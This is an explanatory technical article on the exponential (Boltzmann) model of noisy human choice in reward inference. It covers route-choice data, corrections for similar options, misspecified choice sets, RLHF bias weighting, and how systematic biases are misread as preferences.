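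Because the formula applies to whole paths, lowering β at a confusing junction also has the odd effect of making the driver more likely to go through it. If the junction adds two minutes to her trip, and her β is 0.5 there and 1 elsewhere, the model counts it as adding only one minute. Lowering β in the action-level model would instead make her choice of turn at the junction more random, which is closer to what confusion means.

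### From one moment to the next

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) re-estimates β while a person is moving. In its example, a small drone crosses a room where someone is walking. The drone's model assumes that the person prefers short routes to a known destination and applies the action-level formula to each step. The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them as the person moves. When the lower values become more probable, its predictions spread out and it leaves the person more room.

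For example, suppose the drone considers only β = 0.05 and β = 10, and the person can walk straight ahead or take a sidestep that adds half a metre to the route. One sidestep favours the lower value by about 74 to 1. A straight step favours the higher value by only about 2 to 1, so it takes seven straight steps to outweigh one sidestep. Fisac and colleagues also move the probabilities back towards equality over time, so that older steps count for less.

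The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone, comparing the adaptive method with β fixed at 0.05 or 10:

- When people walked straight to a known destination, all three versions performed similarly.
- When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map, the adaptive drone generally kept a greater distance and also reached its goal sooner.
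- When people headed for a destination the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone kept a similar distance and arrived several seconds sooner.

Because these were recordings, nobody could react to the drone, as people in a real room might.

Fisac and colleagues call β "model confidence", since a person who walks around spilled coffee is not irrational, even if the drone's model fails to predict it. A low β indicates that the model is predicting badly, but not that there is coffee on the floor. This is enough for keeping a safe distance, but not for learning what the person wants. They suggest estimating the destination together with β when there are only a few possible destinations. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) takes this approach, letting both change over time and using sampling on graphics processors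 to predict quickly enough for a moving robot.

### Judging each comparison separately

Developers of language models often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns from their choices to score responses. The exponential model treats each comparison as a choice between two options, so a person prefers response A to response B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the responses' scores.

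In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) give each comparison its own β. A language model judge estimates how likely the chosen response is to reflect a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on the first piece of information. A higher estimate brings β closer to 0, so the comparison counts less.

The researchers tested the method on a dataset covering 29 kinds of bias. They generated the preference labels themselves, with three favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the correct answer. Training on these labels with any fixed positive β makes the reward model score the biased answer higher. If the judge instead gives each biased label a β of 0.1 and the correct label 0.9, the single correct label outweighs the other three.

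Training with the judge's values of β raised the language model's accuracy from 42.4% to 67.6%. Training with fixed values of β lowered it to about 2%. On a second dataset with only 21 test questions, the improvement over the model before this training was not statistically significant.

The gain depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. The method beat a fixed β by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four kinds on which its accuracy was close to chance. Horter and colleagues also relied on labelled data. They used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's verdicts where it was consistently wrong, and they tuned the formula for β on labelled comparisons.

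They acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret people's stated preferences risks paternalism. Their test questions have correct answers, so they could check whether the judge was right to discount a choice. When someone prefers a blunt answer to a tactful one, there is no correct answer to check against, and a judge that mistakes the preference for a bias will discard information about what the person wants.

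## How the set of alternatives changes the prediction

The exponential model's predictions depend on the set of options as well as on the reward and β, because the partition function sums over everything the demonstrator could have done. Adding an option lowers the probability of every existing option by the same proportion, as the independence of irrelevant alternatives (the usual form of Luce's axiom) requires.

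### Red buses and blue buses

The model keeps the odds between two options fixed when a third is added. Debreu objected in 1960 that this is implausible when the new option closely resembles an old one. Economists usually illustrate the objection with buses, as Bierlaire does in *Nested logit models*. A commuter can travel by car or by blue bus. Both take the same time and only time matters, so each has a probability of one half. The bus company then paints half of its buses red. If the observer lists red and blue buses separately, the odds between the car and a blue bus must stay even. The red bus is equally good, so each option gets one third, and the predicted probability of driving falls from 50% to 33%. A commuter who doesn't care about colour would presumably still drive half the time.

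Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, describe a similar traveller who chooses between a train and a bus in one of three colours, and picks the bus 60% of the time whatever its colour. If she could choose among all three buses and the train, she might well take each bus 20% of the time and the train 40%. Luce's rule, fitted to her choices between pairs, predicts 27% for each bus and 18% for the train.

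Their alternative, the *attribute rule*, has two stages. The traveller first chooses an attribute, such as "bus" or "train", with probability proportional to its desirability, and then chooses among the options that have it. The rule also handles partial overlap. Suppose one airline flies to two destinations, and two smaller airlines each fly to a different one of them. A traveller who likes both destinations equally and doesn't care about airlines takes the large airline 75% of the time when only one small airline competes with it, and 50% when both do. Luce's rule, fitted to the 75% figure, predicts 60% when both compete.

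Under Gul and colleagues' behavioural test, two options are duplicates if swapping one for the other leaves the probabilities of all the remaining options unchanged. Physical resemblance can't determine which options are duplicates, because some passengers may care about the colour of the bus. Like the tests of Luce's axiom, the behavioural test requires choices from several sets of options.

### Many poor paths against one good one

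Suppose one path has a reward of 0 and 100 others have a reward of −3 each. At β = 1, the best path has a weight of 1 and each of the others has a weight of exp(−3), or about 0.05. The weights of the 100 worse paths add up to 4.98, so the demonstrator takes the best path with a probability of only about 17%, though it is still about 20 times as likely as any other single path. Having 100 options adds log(100)/β, or about 4.6, to the value of the group, which exceeds the loss of 3. The best path has a probability above one half only if β exceeds about 1.5.

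Whether 17% is reasonable depends on what the 100 paths are. If each has independent advantages that vary from day to day, one of them will often be the best choice, as in the earlier example of a turn that leads to five routes. If they are all the same detour with slightly different lane changes, they get better or worse on the same days. The driver then effectively has two options, and the better one should have a probability of about 95%.

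A map usually contains many poor paths. Suppose a journey has twenty junctions, and a wrong turn at any of them adds one minute before the driver rejoins the route. At β = 1, the driver takes the wrong turn at each junction 27% of the time. The path-level, action-level and causal entropy models all predict more than five detours on an average trip and a perfect trip only about once in 500.

### Why continuous movement makes the problem unavoidable

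An observer can count the routes on a road map, but a hand reaching around a vase can follow infinitely many paths, and almost every path has neighbours a millimetre away. Bobu and colleagues point out that some paths have more neighbours than others. A path through a narrow gap between two obstacles has few, while a path through open space has many. The exponential model therefore predicts that people will mostly go through the open space, even if both ways are equally good.

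With infinitely many paths, the sum in the partition function becomes an integral and the probabilities become a density. The density depends on the *parametrisation*, the choice of numbers used to describe each path. For example, someone slides a cup one metre along a table at a constant speed, taking between 1 and 4 seconds. They don't care how long it takes, so the reward is constant and the density is uniform. If the observer describes each movement by its duration, one third of the range is below 2 seconds, so the model gives a 33% chance of a movement that fast. If the observer uses speed instead, the range is 0.25 to 1 metre per second. Two thirds of that range is above 0.5, so the same movements have a 67% chance.

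The choice of parametrisation also affects the inferred reward. Suppose the person's durations are uniformly distributed. The density over speeds is then proportional to 1/speed², so an observer who works with speeds will fit a reward of −2 log(speed) at β = 1. Halving the speed then appears to be worth about 1.4 units of reward, although the person has no preference. More data won't remove this error. In the terms of Ortega and Braun's derivation, the parametrisation fixes the default behaviour, which the reward modifies. Dividing the space into a grid or sampling a finite set of paths doesn't avoid the choice, because the grid or sampling method determines which regions contain more options.

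### Dividing by the number of similar paths

Bobu and colleagues adapted the attribute rule to continuous movement. Their model, LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), divides each path's exponentiated reward by the density of similar paths:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / ∫ s(φ(ξ), φ(ξ′)) dξ′

Here ξ is a path, φ(ξ) is its list of features, and the integral runs over all possible paths ξ′. The similarity s is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two paths' features. The width σ sets how far apart two paths can be and still count as similar. If the 100 poor paths are nearly identical and differ clearly from the best one, LESS divides the weight of each by about 100, which raises the best path's probability from 17% to 95%.

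For a finite list of distinct paths, LESS reduces to the exponential model when σ is very small, because no path then counts as similar to any other, or very large, because all paths are then equally similar. Bobu and colleagues choose the σ that makes a sample of paths most probable under a smoothed density. Their printed formula counts each path as its own neighbour, which would push σ to zero, so a working version must omit that term.

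Predictions under LESS still depend partly on parametrisation. With a small σ and a continuum of paths, the predicted distribution of features no longer depends on how the observer describes the paths, but it does depend on the scale of the features. In the cup example, the probability of a movement under 2 seconds would still be 33% with duration as the feature and 67% with speed.

Bobu and colleagues asked 80 people online to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid, and excluded three who failed an attention check. The control group chose between a left and a right path of equal length, and 47.5% went left. Another group of 37 saw two additional paths on the right, with the same length and number of turns as the original one. The exponential model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. In the experiment, 41% did, as if the three right-hand paths counted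 as about 1.3 options.

The result differed significantly from the exponential prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). The test treated both predictions as exact, but they came from a control group of only 40 people. The percentages correspond to 19 of 40 and 15 of 37 going left, and allowing for chance variation in both groups raises the p-value against the exponential model to about 0.08. Participants also preferred one of the right-hand paths to the other two, which neither model predicted.

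### What crowding does to inference

Similar paths also affect how much an observer learns from each choice. Suppose there is one path on the left and three similar paths on the right, and the observer knows that the person prefers one side by one unit of reward, but not which side. Under the exponential model with β = 1, seeing her take the left path multiplies the odds that she prefers the left by 4.4, while seeing her take one of the right-hand paths multiplies the odds that she prefers the right by only 1.7. If LESS treats the three right-hand paths as duplicates, both factors are 2.7.

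In simulations, Bobu and colleagues found that each model inferred rewards better when it had also generated the demonstrations. They then tested both models on a robot arm with seven joints. Twelve people guided the arm to carry a coffee mug while staying close to a table, away from a laptop, or away from their own body. The researchers estimated the partition function from ten sets of sampled paths and measured how much the inferred rewards varied across them.

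From a single demonstration in the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results than the exponential model with sets of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but there was no clear difference with 300 or 1,000. The table task showed a similar trend, while in the third task the methods differed only with 1,000 paths. When the researchers combined all twelve demonstrations, LESS was less consistent, most visibly with the smallest sets. They suggest that the exponential model's results were stable because it relied mainly on the few demonstrations in sparse regions. They could not check whether the stable results were also accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

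### Corrections from transport research

Transport researchers have dealt with overlapping routes for decades. One of their models, the *recursive logit*, applies Rust's model to a road network. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) explain in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that it gives the same distribution over paths as maximum entropy IRL. Corrections developed for one therefore apply to the other.

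The *nested logit* groups similar options. It uses the ordinary β for the choice between groups and a higher value, β_g, for the choice within a group. A group of n equally good options then counts as n^(β/β_g) options. For the commuter with two colours of bus, a ratio β/β_g of 1 gives the ordinary model, in which she drives 33% of the time. She drives 41% of the time if the ratio is one half, and almost 50% if it is near zero. In the user study with three right-hand paths, a ratio of about 0.26 would reproduce the observed 41%.

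Groups suit buses better than routes, because a route can share its first kilometre with one competitor and its last with another. The *path-size logit* therefore measures overlap road by road. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* calls it (2022) arguably the most common model of route choice, and *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026) still uses it. It multiplies each route's exponentiated reward by a path size:

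PS_i = Σ_a (L_a / L_i) × (1 / N_a)

where the sum runs over the roads a on route i, L_a is the length of the road, L_i is the length of the route, and N_a is the number of listed routes that use the road. Suppose three equally good routes are each 10 km long, and two of them share 8 km. The separate route has a path size of 1. Each overlapping route has 0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The probabilities are then 45% for the separate route and 27% for each of the others, instead of one third each.

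The path size depends on which routes are on the list, a weakness that *Incorporating graph neural network into route choice model* (2025) notes. Suppose the observer adds a version of the separate route with a 50 km loop in the middle. Nobody would drive it, but it uses every road on the separate route, so that route's path size halves and its probability falls from 45% to 29%.

| Correction | When two options count as similar | What the observer must supply |
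|---|---|---|
| Nested logit | They belong to the same group | The groups, and a value of β_g for each |
| Path-size logit | They use the same roads | A list of plausible routes, and the length of each shared road |
| LESS | They have similar features | The features people use to judge similarity, their scale, and the width σ |

LESS and the path-size logit can differ on whether two routes are duplicates. Two routes on opposite sides of a city may have the same travel time and number of turns. If those are the only features, LESS treats the routes as duplicates, while the path-size logit treats them as entirely separate. Drivers who know one side of the city better would probably also treat them as separate.

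Another approach is to remove implausible options. Tran, Mai and Hoang (2025), in *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis*, object that the recursive logit gives some probability to every path, including those that would miss a deadline or drain an electric car's battery. Their version adds to the state how much of a limited resource, such as time or battery charge, has been used so far, and excludes any path that exceeds the limit. If every step uses some of the resource, this also rules out endless loops, so the partition function is always finite. Excluding paths raises the probabilities of those that remain, so the model fits at least as well as the original whenever all the recorded trips are within the limit. A better fit is therefore not evidence that drivers had the limit in mind. The model also keeps near-duplicate paths that are within the limit.

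### Assuming options the person did not have

An observer can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one she noticed. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

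Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes on four grids containing a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person chose the best demonstration available to them, and a robot used the exponential model to infer the reward from it, assuming a different list of options. The researchers compared the robot's performance with what it would have achieved using the correct list. The table shows the average loss, where a negative number means the wrong list helped.

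| Robot's list compared with the person's | Person could choose the best option | Only the robot's list had the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Missing some of the person's options | 0.04 | Impossible |
| Containing extra options | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Missing some and containing extra ones | −0.001 | 2.06 |

When the person can choose the best option, they make the same choice from either list. Swapping the two lists then turns a loss into an equal gain, which explains the figures of 0.04 and −0.04. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is zero if each pair of lists is equally likely to occur either way round. But a list that is too short still tends to make the robot overconfident, and one that is too long makes it underconfident.

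The worst case occurs when the robot's list of the person's options includes a better option that the person didn't have and leaves out options that the person rejected. The person's choice can then be the worst on the list, which makes the robot infer the opposite of what the person wants. In one simulation, the person had only two paths, both bad, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained shorter paths with less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long paths and plenty of lava. The median loss was zero, but the largest was 24.7.

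The same reversal can happen with the driver who cares only about time. Suppose roadworks close the motorway and the ring road, so she takes the river road (13 minutes) instead of a farm lane (20 minutes). An observer who doesn't know about the roadworks or the lane thinks she chose the slowest of three roads. At β = 1, her choice then favours the false hypothesis that she likes long journeys over the true one by 24 to 1. If the observer adds the lane to the list but leaves the closed roads on it, the odds become 39 to 1 in favour of the true hypothesis. The observer would still find it more plausible, by about 7 to 1, that she doesn't care about time at all than that she cares only about time.

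Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a long list of options when in doubt. A long list is more likely to include whatever the person rejected, but it doesn't help in the peanut example, where the robot's list is already too long. They found a similar failure on a fifth grid, where the person considered only paths that ended at the goal. The robot's list had one extra path, which avoided the lava by never reaching the goal, and the loss was 0.67.

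The simulated people were not noisy, but with a noisy demonstrator, a longer list also brings back the problem of many poor paths. Freedman and colleagues propose that the robot look for choices that make little sense given its list, then ask the person which options they had.

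## How well the model predicts what people do

Once an observer has fixed a reward and a value of β, the exponential model makes four claims that records of behaviour can contradict:

- People make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, and the frequency falls exponentially with the cost.
- They choose equally good options equally often.
- Their mistakes are independent, so what they did last time doesn't help to predict what they will do next in the same situation.
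- One value of β applies to all their choices.

These claims are hard to test outside the laboratory because nobody knows the true reward. If drivers keep taking a slow road, the model of their choices may be wrong, or they may like something about the road that the observer left out of the reward.

### Small detours and large ones

Detours that add a lot of time are rarer than those that add a little, as the model predicts. In *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, Zhu and Levinson (2015) tracked cars around Minneapolis and St Paul by GPS for up to 13 weeks and used the same cars to measure how long each road took to drive. Drivers followed the fastest route exactly on about 34% of trips. They lost less than 30 seconds on about half of trips and less than five minutes on almost 90%.

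The losses don't follow a single exponential curve, though. If the share of trips halved with every 30 seconds lost, only about one trip in a thousand would lose more than five minutes, but about one in ten does. A map usually contains more slow routes than fast ones, which would raise the share of long detours even if each slow route were unlikely. Drivers may also differ in β, and a mixture of careful and careless drivers produces more large losses than a group with one intermediate β. Some detours may have been deliberate, since Zhu and Levinson's method could miss a stop made with the engine running, such as a parent dropping off a child.

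In *Investigation of Driver Route Choice Behaviour using Bluetooth Data*, Kottayil, Tsoleridis and colleagues (2020) tracked drivers' routes with roadside sensors around Chesterfield, England. When the available routes differed clearly in length, 71% of drivers took the shortest, compared with 27% when the lengths were similar. The exponential model predicts this kind of drop, but it never gives the best of three routes a probability below one third. It can therefore produce 27% only if drivers had at least four routes or cared about something besides distance.

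Researchers often remove the trips that would test this claim hardest. Ziebart and colleagues discarded roughly 30% of their taxi trips as too short, circular or noisy, and Google's researchers removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long. Many of these trips probably had recording faults or unrecorded stops, but the filters also remove the largest mistakes.

### Predicting the routes of taxis and Google Maps users

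Ziebart and colleagues' comparison on 7,403 taxi trips also included two methods that don't use the exponential. One predicts that drivers take the fastest route, based on the speed of each road. The other, maximum margin planning, learns a weight for each road feature but doesn't give probabilities.

| Method | Average overlap with the actual route | Trips with at least 90% overlap | Average log probability |
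|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | None |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | None |
| Action-level model | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Path-level model | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The path-level model's predictions overlapped with the actual routes by 6.4 percentage points more than the fastest routes did, a modest gain. Nearly half of that gain comes from learning road costs, which maximum margin planning also does without a model of noise. The path-level model's overlap was only 1.5 points higher than the action-level model's. The log probabilities differ more, but the paper describes the trips used to compute them as training data in one place and as withheld data in another.

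*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* made a similar comparison, using 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation. Because worldwide training took a lot of computation, the researchers first tested the methods in nine cities, including Cairo, Cologne and Orlando. The table shows how often each method predicted a driver's exact route. The linear reward is a weighted sum of road features, and the richest reward combines a neural network with a separate number for every road segment.

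| Behavioural model | Linear reward | Richest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Single best route | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Action-level model | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Path-level model | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Hybrid, noisy for a limited number of steps | 45.5% | 50.3% |

Travel time with hand-tuned penalties scored 42.7% in the same cities. Allowing for noise raised accuracy by about three percentage points and the richer reward raised it by four to five, but the choice among the three noisy models hardly affected it.

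The hybrid worked best with ten noisy steps, a small part of an average drive of about 100 segments. It trained 70% faster than the path-level model. The researchers suggest that people may consider all paths within some horizon and approximate beyond it. The evidence for this is weak, because the hybrid's lead over the next-best method was only 0.23 percentage points for cars (p = 0.051) and 0.18 for two-wheelers (p = 0.122), though the researchers count both as significant.

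Exact matches depend only on which route has the highest reward, so they barely test the exponential itself, and a model can improve on them while its probabilities become badly wrong. Replacing the linear reward with a separate number for each segment raised the path-level model's exact matches from 45.2% to 49.2%, but lowered the average log probability of the actual routes from −4.4 to −26.7. Adding the neural network raised it to −2.9. With linear rewards, the action-level model gave drivers' actual routes a higher probability than the path-level model did, the reverse of the Pittsburgh result.

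### Equally good routes

*An Example of Complex Pedestrian Route Choice* (Gräßle and Kretz, 2010) describes a public place where pedestrians can take either of two routes that look almost symmetrical. Almost everyone takes the same one, even though the other is shorter and quicker. The exponential model would predict a nearly even split. Gräßle and Kretz offer several possible causes of the preference, all small departures from symmetry. At β = 1, a reward difference must be about three units to produce a 95% majority, which is a lot for a slight asymmetry. A much higher β would also fit, but it would imply that these pedestrians hardly ever make mistakes elsewhere.

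Return journeys on foot allow a cleaner comparison, because each route has the same length in both directions. If people minimise distance with some noise, as in the path-level model, each route should be equally common both ways. *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities* (2021) gives examples of people who walk out by one route and back by another. It argues that such asymmetry would mean noisy distance minimisation is not the only major influence on their paths.

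In its alternative model, people prefer streets that point towards their destination. Each street has a penalty equal to its length multiplied by the angle between the street and the direction of the destination. These angles change on the way back, so the best route can change too. An observer could replace distance with this penalty and keep the exponential, so the asymmetry is better evidence against distance as the reward than against the exponential. The action-level model would even predict some asymmetry with distance as the reward, because label bias depends on where the routes divide.

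### Mistakes that repeat

The assumption that mistakes are independent is less accurate. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is better. If the observer already knows the reward, the exponential model predicts route B as confidently on the fifth day as on the first, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the earlier ones.

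Real drivers are more consistent than the model predicts. In *Understanding individual routing behaviour* (2016), Lima, Stanojevic and colleagues followed 526 private cars in four European cities over 18 months. Drivers used only one route on a third of regular journeys, and one route tended to dominate once a driver had repeated a journey more than 20 times. Drivers' favourite routes differed from the first choice of a popular online routing service in about 53% of cases. On about 34% of regular journeys, none of the driver's routes matched any of the service's suggestions. Lima and colleagues caution that these suggestions are not optimal in absolute terms.

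*Empirical Study of Effect of Dynamic Travel Time Information* lists four types of driver from an experiment with 20 trips and two routes. One type picks a route arbitrarily and takes it on every trip. If the routes were equally good and the choices independent, a driver would take the same route all 20 times in about one of every half a million attempts.

Repetition makes an observer overconfident about the reward. In the earlier example of a driver who might care only about time or might also mind left turns, each ring-road trip multiplied the odds that she minds left turns by about 2.6, so twenty trips multiply the odds by about 150 million. If she decided on the ring road once and then stopped thinking about it, the twenty trips reflect only one decision and should multiply the odds by 2.6.

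Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative, the *Boltzmann policy distribution*, applies the exponential to policies:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

The person draws one policy and keeps it, so each action is evidence about the next. For example, a driver chooses every day between the motorway and a ring road that is one minute slower. Her policy may be to always take the motorway, always take the ring road, or toss a coin each morning. At β = 1, if we score each policy by its average reward per trip, the chance that she takes the ring road is 34% on the first day and 95% after she has taken it four days in a row. The exponential model applied to each trip gives 27% both times.

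Most tasks allow infinitely many policies, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution over policies with a neural network. The network receives the current situation and a list of 1,000 random numbers, and each list makes it follow a different policy. Training favours policies that earn a high reward but also keeps them varied. A second network, trained on thousands of simulated players, learns to predict a player's next action from their earlier ones.

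One study tested the exponential model on Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The game's objective supplied a known reward, and the data were recordings of pairs of people playing in three kitchens. The exponential model predicted the players' next actions no better than chance in any kitchen. An alternative model, which uses a probability distribution over policies, adapted to each player within a recording of about three minutes and predicted almost as well as a model trained on other people's recordings.

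Part of this gap comes from pauses in play rather than repeated mistakes. The game advances almost seven times a second, and in most of the recorded actions the player does nothing. A model of a player who nearly always acts well predicts these pauses badly. When Laidlaw and Dragan left the pauses out, the exponential model predicted better, though still worse than the other two. They also set β to 10 instead of fitting it to the recordings, because noisier simulated players scored almost nothing. A lower β might have predicted real players better.

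The researchers also trained robot players to cooperate with each model's simulated humans, then paired them with a simulated player that imitated real ones. Robots trained with the policy distribution did better than those trained with the exponential model. Surprisingly, letting a robot remember its partner's earlier actions made little difference, so the advantage probably didn't come from adapting to each partner's habits.

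### Whether β stays the same

There is little direct evidence on whether β is stable. In the small study by Ghosal and colleagues, participants made almost no errors when comparing trajectories but many when demonstrating them, so β varied with the task. Lerner argues that simple algorithms working alongside people often overestimate human rationality, which would mean that people's β in those settings is lower than the algorithms assume.

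Route records can make β seem to vary when it is constant. Zhu and Levinson found that drivers took exactly the fastest route on 13.5% of commutes, compared with 34% of all trips. For destinations about 20 miles away, only around 5% of trips even approximately followed the fastest route. People might choose less carefully on long trips, but a constant β also predicts this pattern. A driver who chooses correctly at 95% of junctions gets through five junctions without a mistake 77% of the time, but through fifty only 8% of the time.

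The value of β also depends on what the observer includes in the reward. For the worldwide model, Google's researchers set β three times as high for rewards with a separate number for each segment as for linear rewards. A plausible reason is that a more detailed reward explains more of the drivers' behaviour and leaves less to noise. If so, there is no reason to expect a β fitted for one reward to be right for another.

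### Choices between gambles

Experiments with gambles come closer to testing the model with a known reward, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and probabilities. The *expected value* of a gamble is its average payoff, so a 50% chance of $10 has an expected value of $5. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) analysed 9,831 problems from a public dataset. In each problem, at least 15 people chose between two gambles, five times each. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value.

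Liu and colleagues also report a mean squared error of 0.258 for the same comparison. The two figures are consistent if the comparison used only the majority's choice in each problem, in which case the majority chose the gamble with the higher expected value in about 74% of problems. Random noise can't easily explain the other 26%. If expected value is the reward, the exponential model gives the better gamble a probability above one half at every positive β. The majority should therefore choose the worse gamble only by chance, when the sample is small and the two gambles are nearly equal in expected value.

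Expected value may not be the right reward, since someone can reasonably prefer a certain $5 to an even chance of $10. But a general dislike of risk doesn't explain the results either. Liu and colleagues describe a pattern that Kahneman and Tversky identified in 1979, in which people seek risk when they have a small chance of a gain and avoid it when the chance is moderate or large, and do the reverse with losses. An observer can keep the exponential by also modelling how people distort probabilities, but the exponent then describes their misjudgements as well as what they want.

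### How people interpret one another

The evidence is much more favourable for the separate claim that people *interpret* others as noisily optimal. Liu and colleagues cite Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), among others, as finding that people infer what others want as if those others acted rationally. They also describe a 2017 experiment by Jern and colleagues in which participants ranked 47 choices between bundles of sweets by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, giving up two other sweets to get it is stronger evidence than giving up one.

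Jern and colleagues compared these rankings with ones they calculated by applying Bayes' rule to a model of rational choice, for which Liu and colleagues give the exponential formula. The correlation was 0.98. When the bundles contained electric shocks instead of sweets, it was between 0.90 and 0.93, depending on how they measured preference in the calculation.

These results support the exponential model as folk psychology, the theory people use to explain each other's behaviour. They are not evidence that people behave as the model predicts, and judging by the gambles, people often don't. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, who found that people predict others' choices to be closer to risk-neutral than their own choices are.

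Asking a person whether an inferred reward looks plausible is a weak check, because the person probably assumes, as the algorithm does, that the demonstrator is noisily optimal. Using a language model as the judge may not help. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to reason step by step about what people would choose, it predicted the gamble with the higher expected value in about 97% of problems. Its rankings in the sweets task correlated at 0.97 with people's. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, it gave less rational answers that were closer to what the human participants had chosen.

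### Good predictions from a wrong reward

Predictions test the reward and the behavioural model together, so an error in one can compensate for an error in the other or in the data. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* gives an example from Nottingham, where the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closes. The fitted reward compensated with a large bonus for the gated segment. The bonus improves predictions, but drivers presumably don't particularly like that segment. Correcting the map but keeping the bonus would make the model predict too many trips through the gate. According to the paper, its method will learn some rewards that do not reflect users' true preferences.

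The taxi model has a similar oddity. Ziebart and colleagues fitted a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which helps to make routes with many short roads less likely under the model. Drivers may well dislike such routes, but they don't experience segments as the map defines them. Splitting every segment on the map in two would double the total penalty without changing the journey.

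Accuracy also gives an observer little help in choosing a behavioural model. The action-level, path-level and hybrid models make different assumptions about how a reward produces behaviour, but on Google's data they all predicted about half of the routes exactly, and their accuracies differed by only a fraction of a percentage point. High accuracy under any of these models wouldn't show whether a driver takes the ring road because she likes it or out of habit.

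Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if the exponential model can't explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. They expect the policy distribution to infer rewards better, but left that test to later work. Their claim about the exponential model is too strong. A driver who takes the faster of two roads every day for a year is far more consistent than the model predicts at β = 1, but an observer who assumes the model will still correctly conclude that she prefers to save time. Poor predictions lead to a wrong reward only when the demonstrator's errors resemble the effects of a preference they don't have.

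## Systematic errors read as preferences

A driver who misjudges travel times at random will sometimes take the slower road, but over many trips she still takes the faster one more often. Errors like these are *noise*, and the exponential model allows for them. A *bias* pushes a person's choices in the same direction every time, so recording more choices doesn't average it out, and the observer can mistake it for a preference.

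Suppose a woman chooses each morning between a doughnut and a healthy breakfast. The pleasure of the doughnut is worth 3 units to her and the later health benefit of the other breakfast is worth 5, so she values the healthy breakfast more by 2 units. But she has *present bias*, which means that when she chooses, she counts later benefits at only a third of their value, and the healthy breakfast seems worth about 1.7. If she chooses between these distorted values with β = 1, she eats the doughnut about 8 times in 10.

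An observer who doesn't know about the bias assumes the exponential model with β = 1 and considers two hypotheses equally plausible at first, the true one and one in which the two values are swapped. Each doughnut multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong hypothesis by exp(2), or about 7.4, and each healthy breakfast divides them by the same amount. After eight doughnuts and two healthy breakfasts, the odds in favour of the wrong hypothesis are exp(12), or about 160,000 to 1. After twenty breakfasts in the same proportions, they are about 26 billion to 1.

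If she instead had no present bias but made random errors through inattention, choosing the healthy breakfast only 6 times in 10, the odds after ten breakfasts would be 55 to 1 in favour of the truth, and more data would increase them.

An observer who put no limits on what she might value would conclude that she prefers the doughnut by about 1.4 units. This reward predicts her breakfasts perfectly, so her choices give the observer no evidence that it is wrong.

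Asking more people doesn't correct a bias they share. Horter and colleagues give the example of the Linda problem, in which people read about an outspoken woman who cares about social justice and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second description, although it can't be more probable than the first. A reward model trained on their answers would learn to score the wrong answer higher.

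### Building biases into the Bellman equation

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan measured how various biases affect reward inference. They used only simulated demonstrators, for two reasons. First, real people have a mixture of biases, including some not yet identified, and researchers can't choose which ones a person has. Second, researchers can't check an inferred reward against what a real person wants, because even if they asked, interpreting the answer would require assumptions about the same biases.

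Each simulated person has a known reward and a known bias, so the researchers could check every inference. But each person has only one bias, of constant strength, and the simulations include only biases that can be written as an equation.

The rational person in these simulations plans with the ordinary Bellman equation:

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′))

Each bias changes one part of it.

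| Bias | Change to the equation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | An average that favours better actions replaces the maximum | She sometimes picks worse actions, and expects to do so later |
| Illusion of control | A power n applies to the probabilities | If n is above 1, likely outcomes seem almost certain |
| Optimism or pessimism | Probabilities depend on how good the outcomes are | Good outcomes seem too likely, or too unlikely |
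| Prospect bias | Logarithms shrink large gains and losses, and a factor c multiplies losses | She is less sensitive to size and, if c is large, focuses on avoiding losses |
| Extremal bias | A maximum partly replaces the sum of present and later rewards | She cares about the most rewarding moment |
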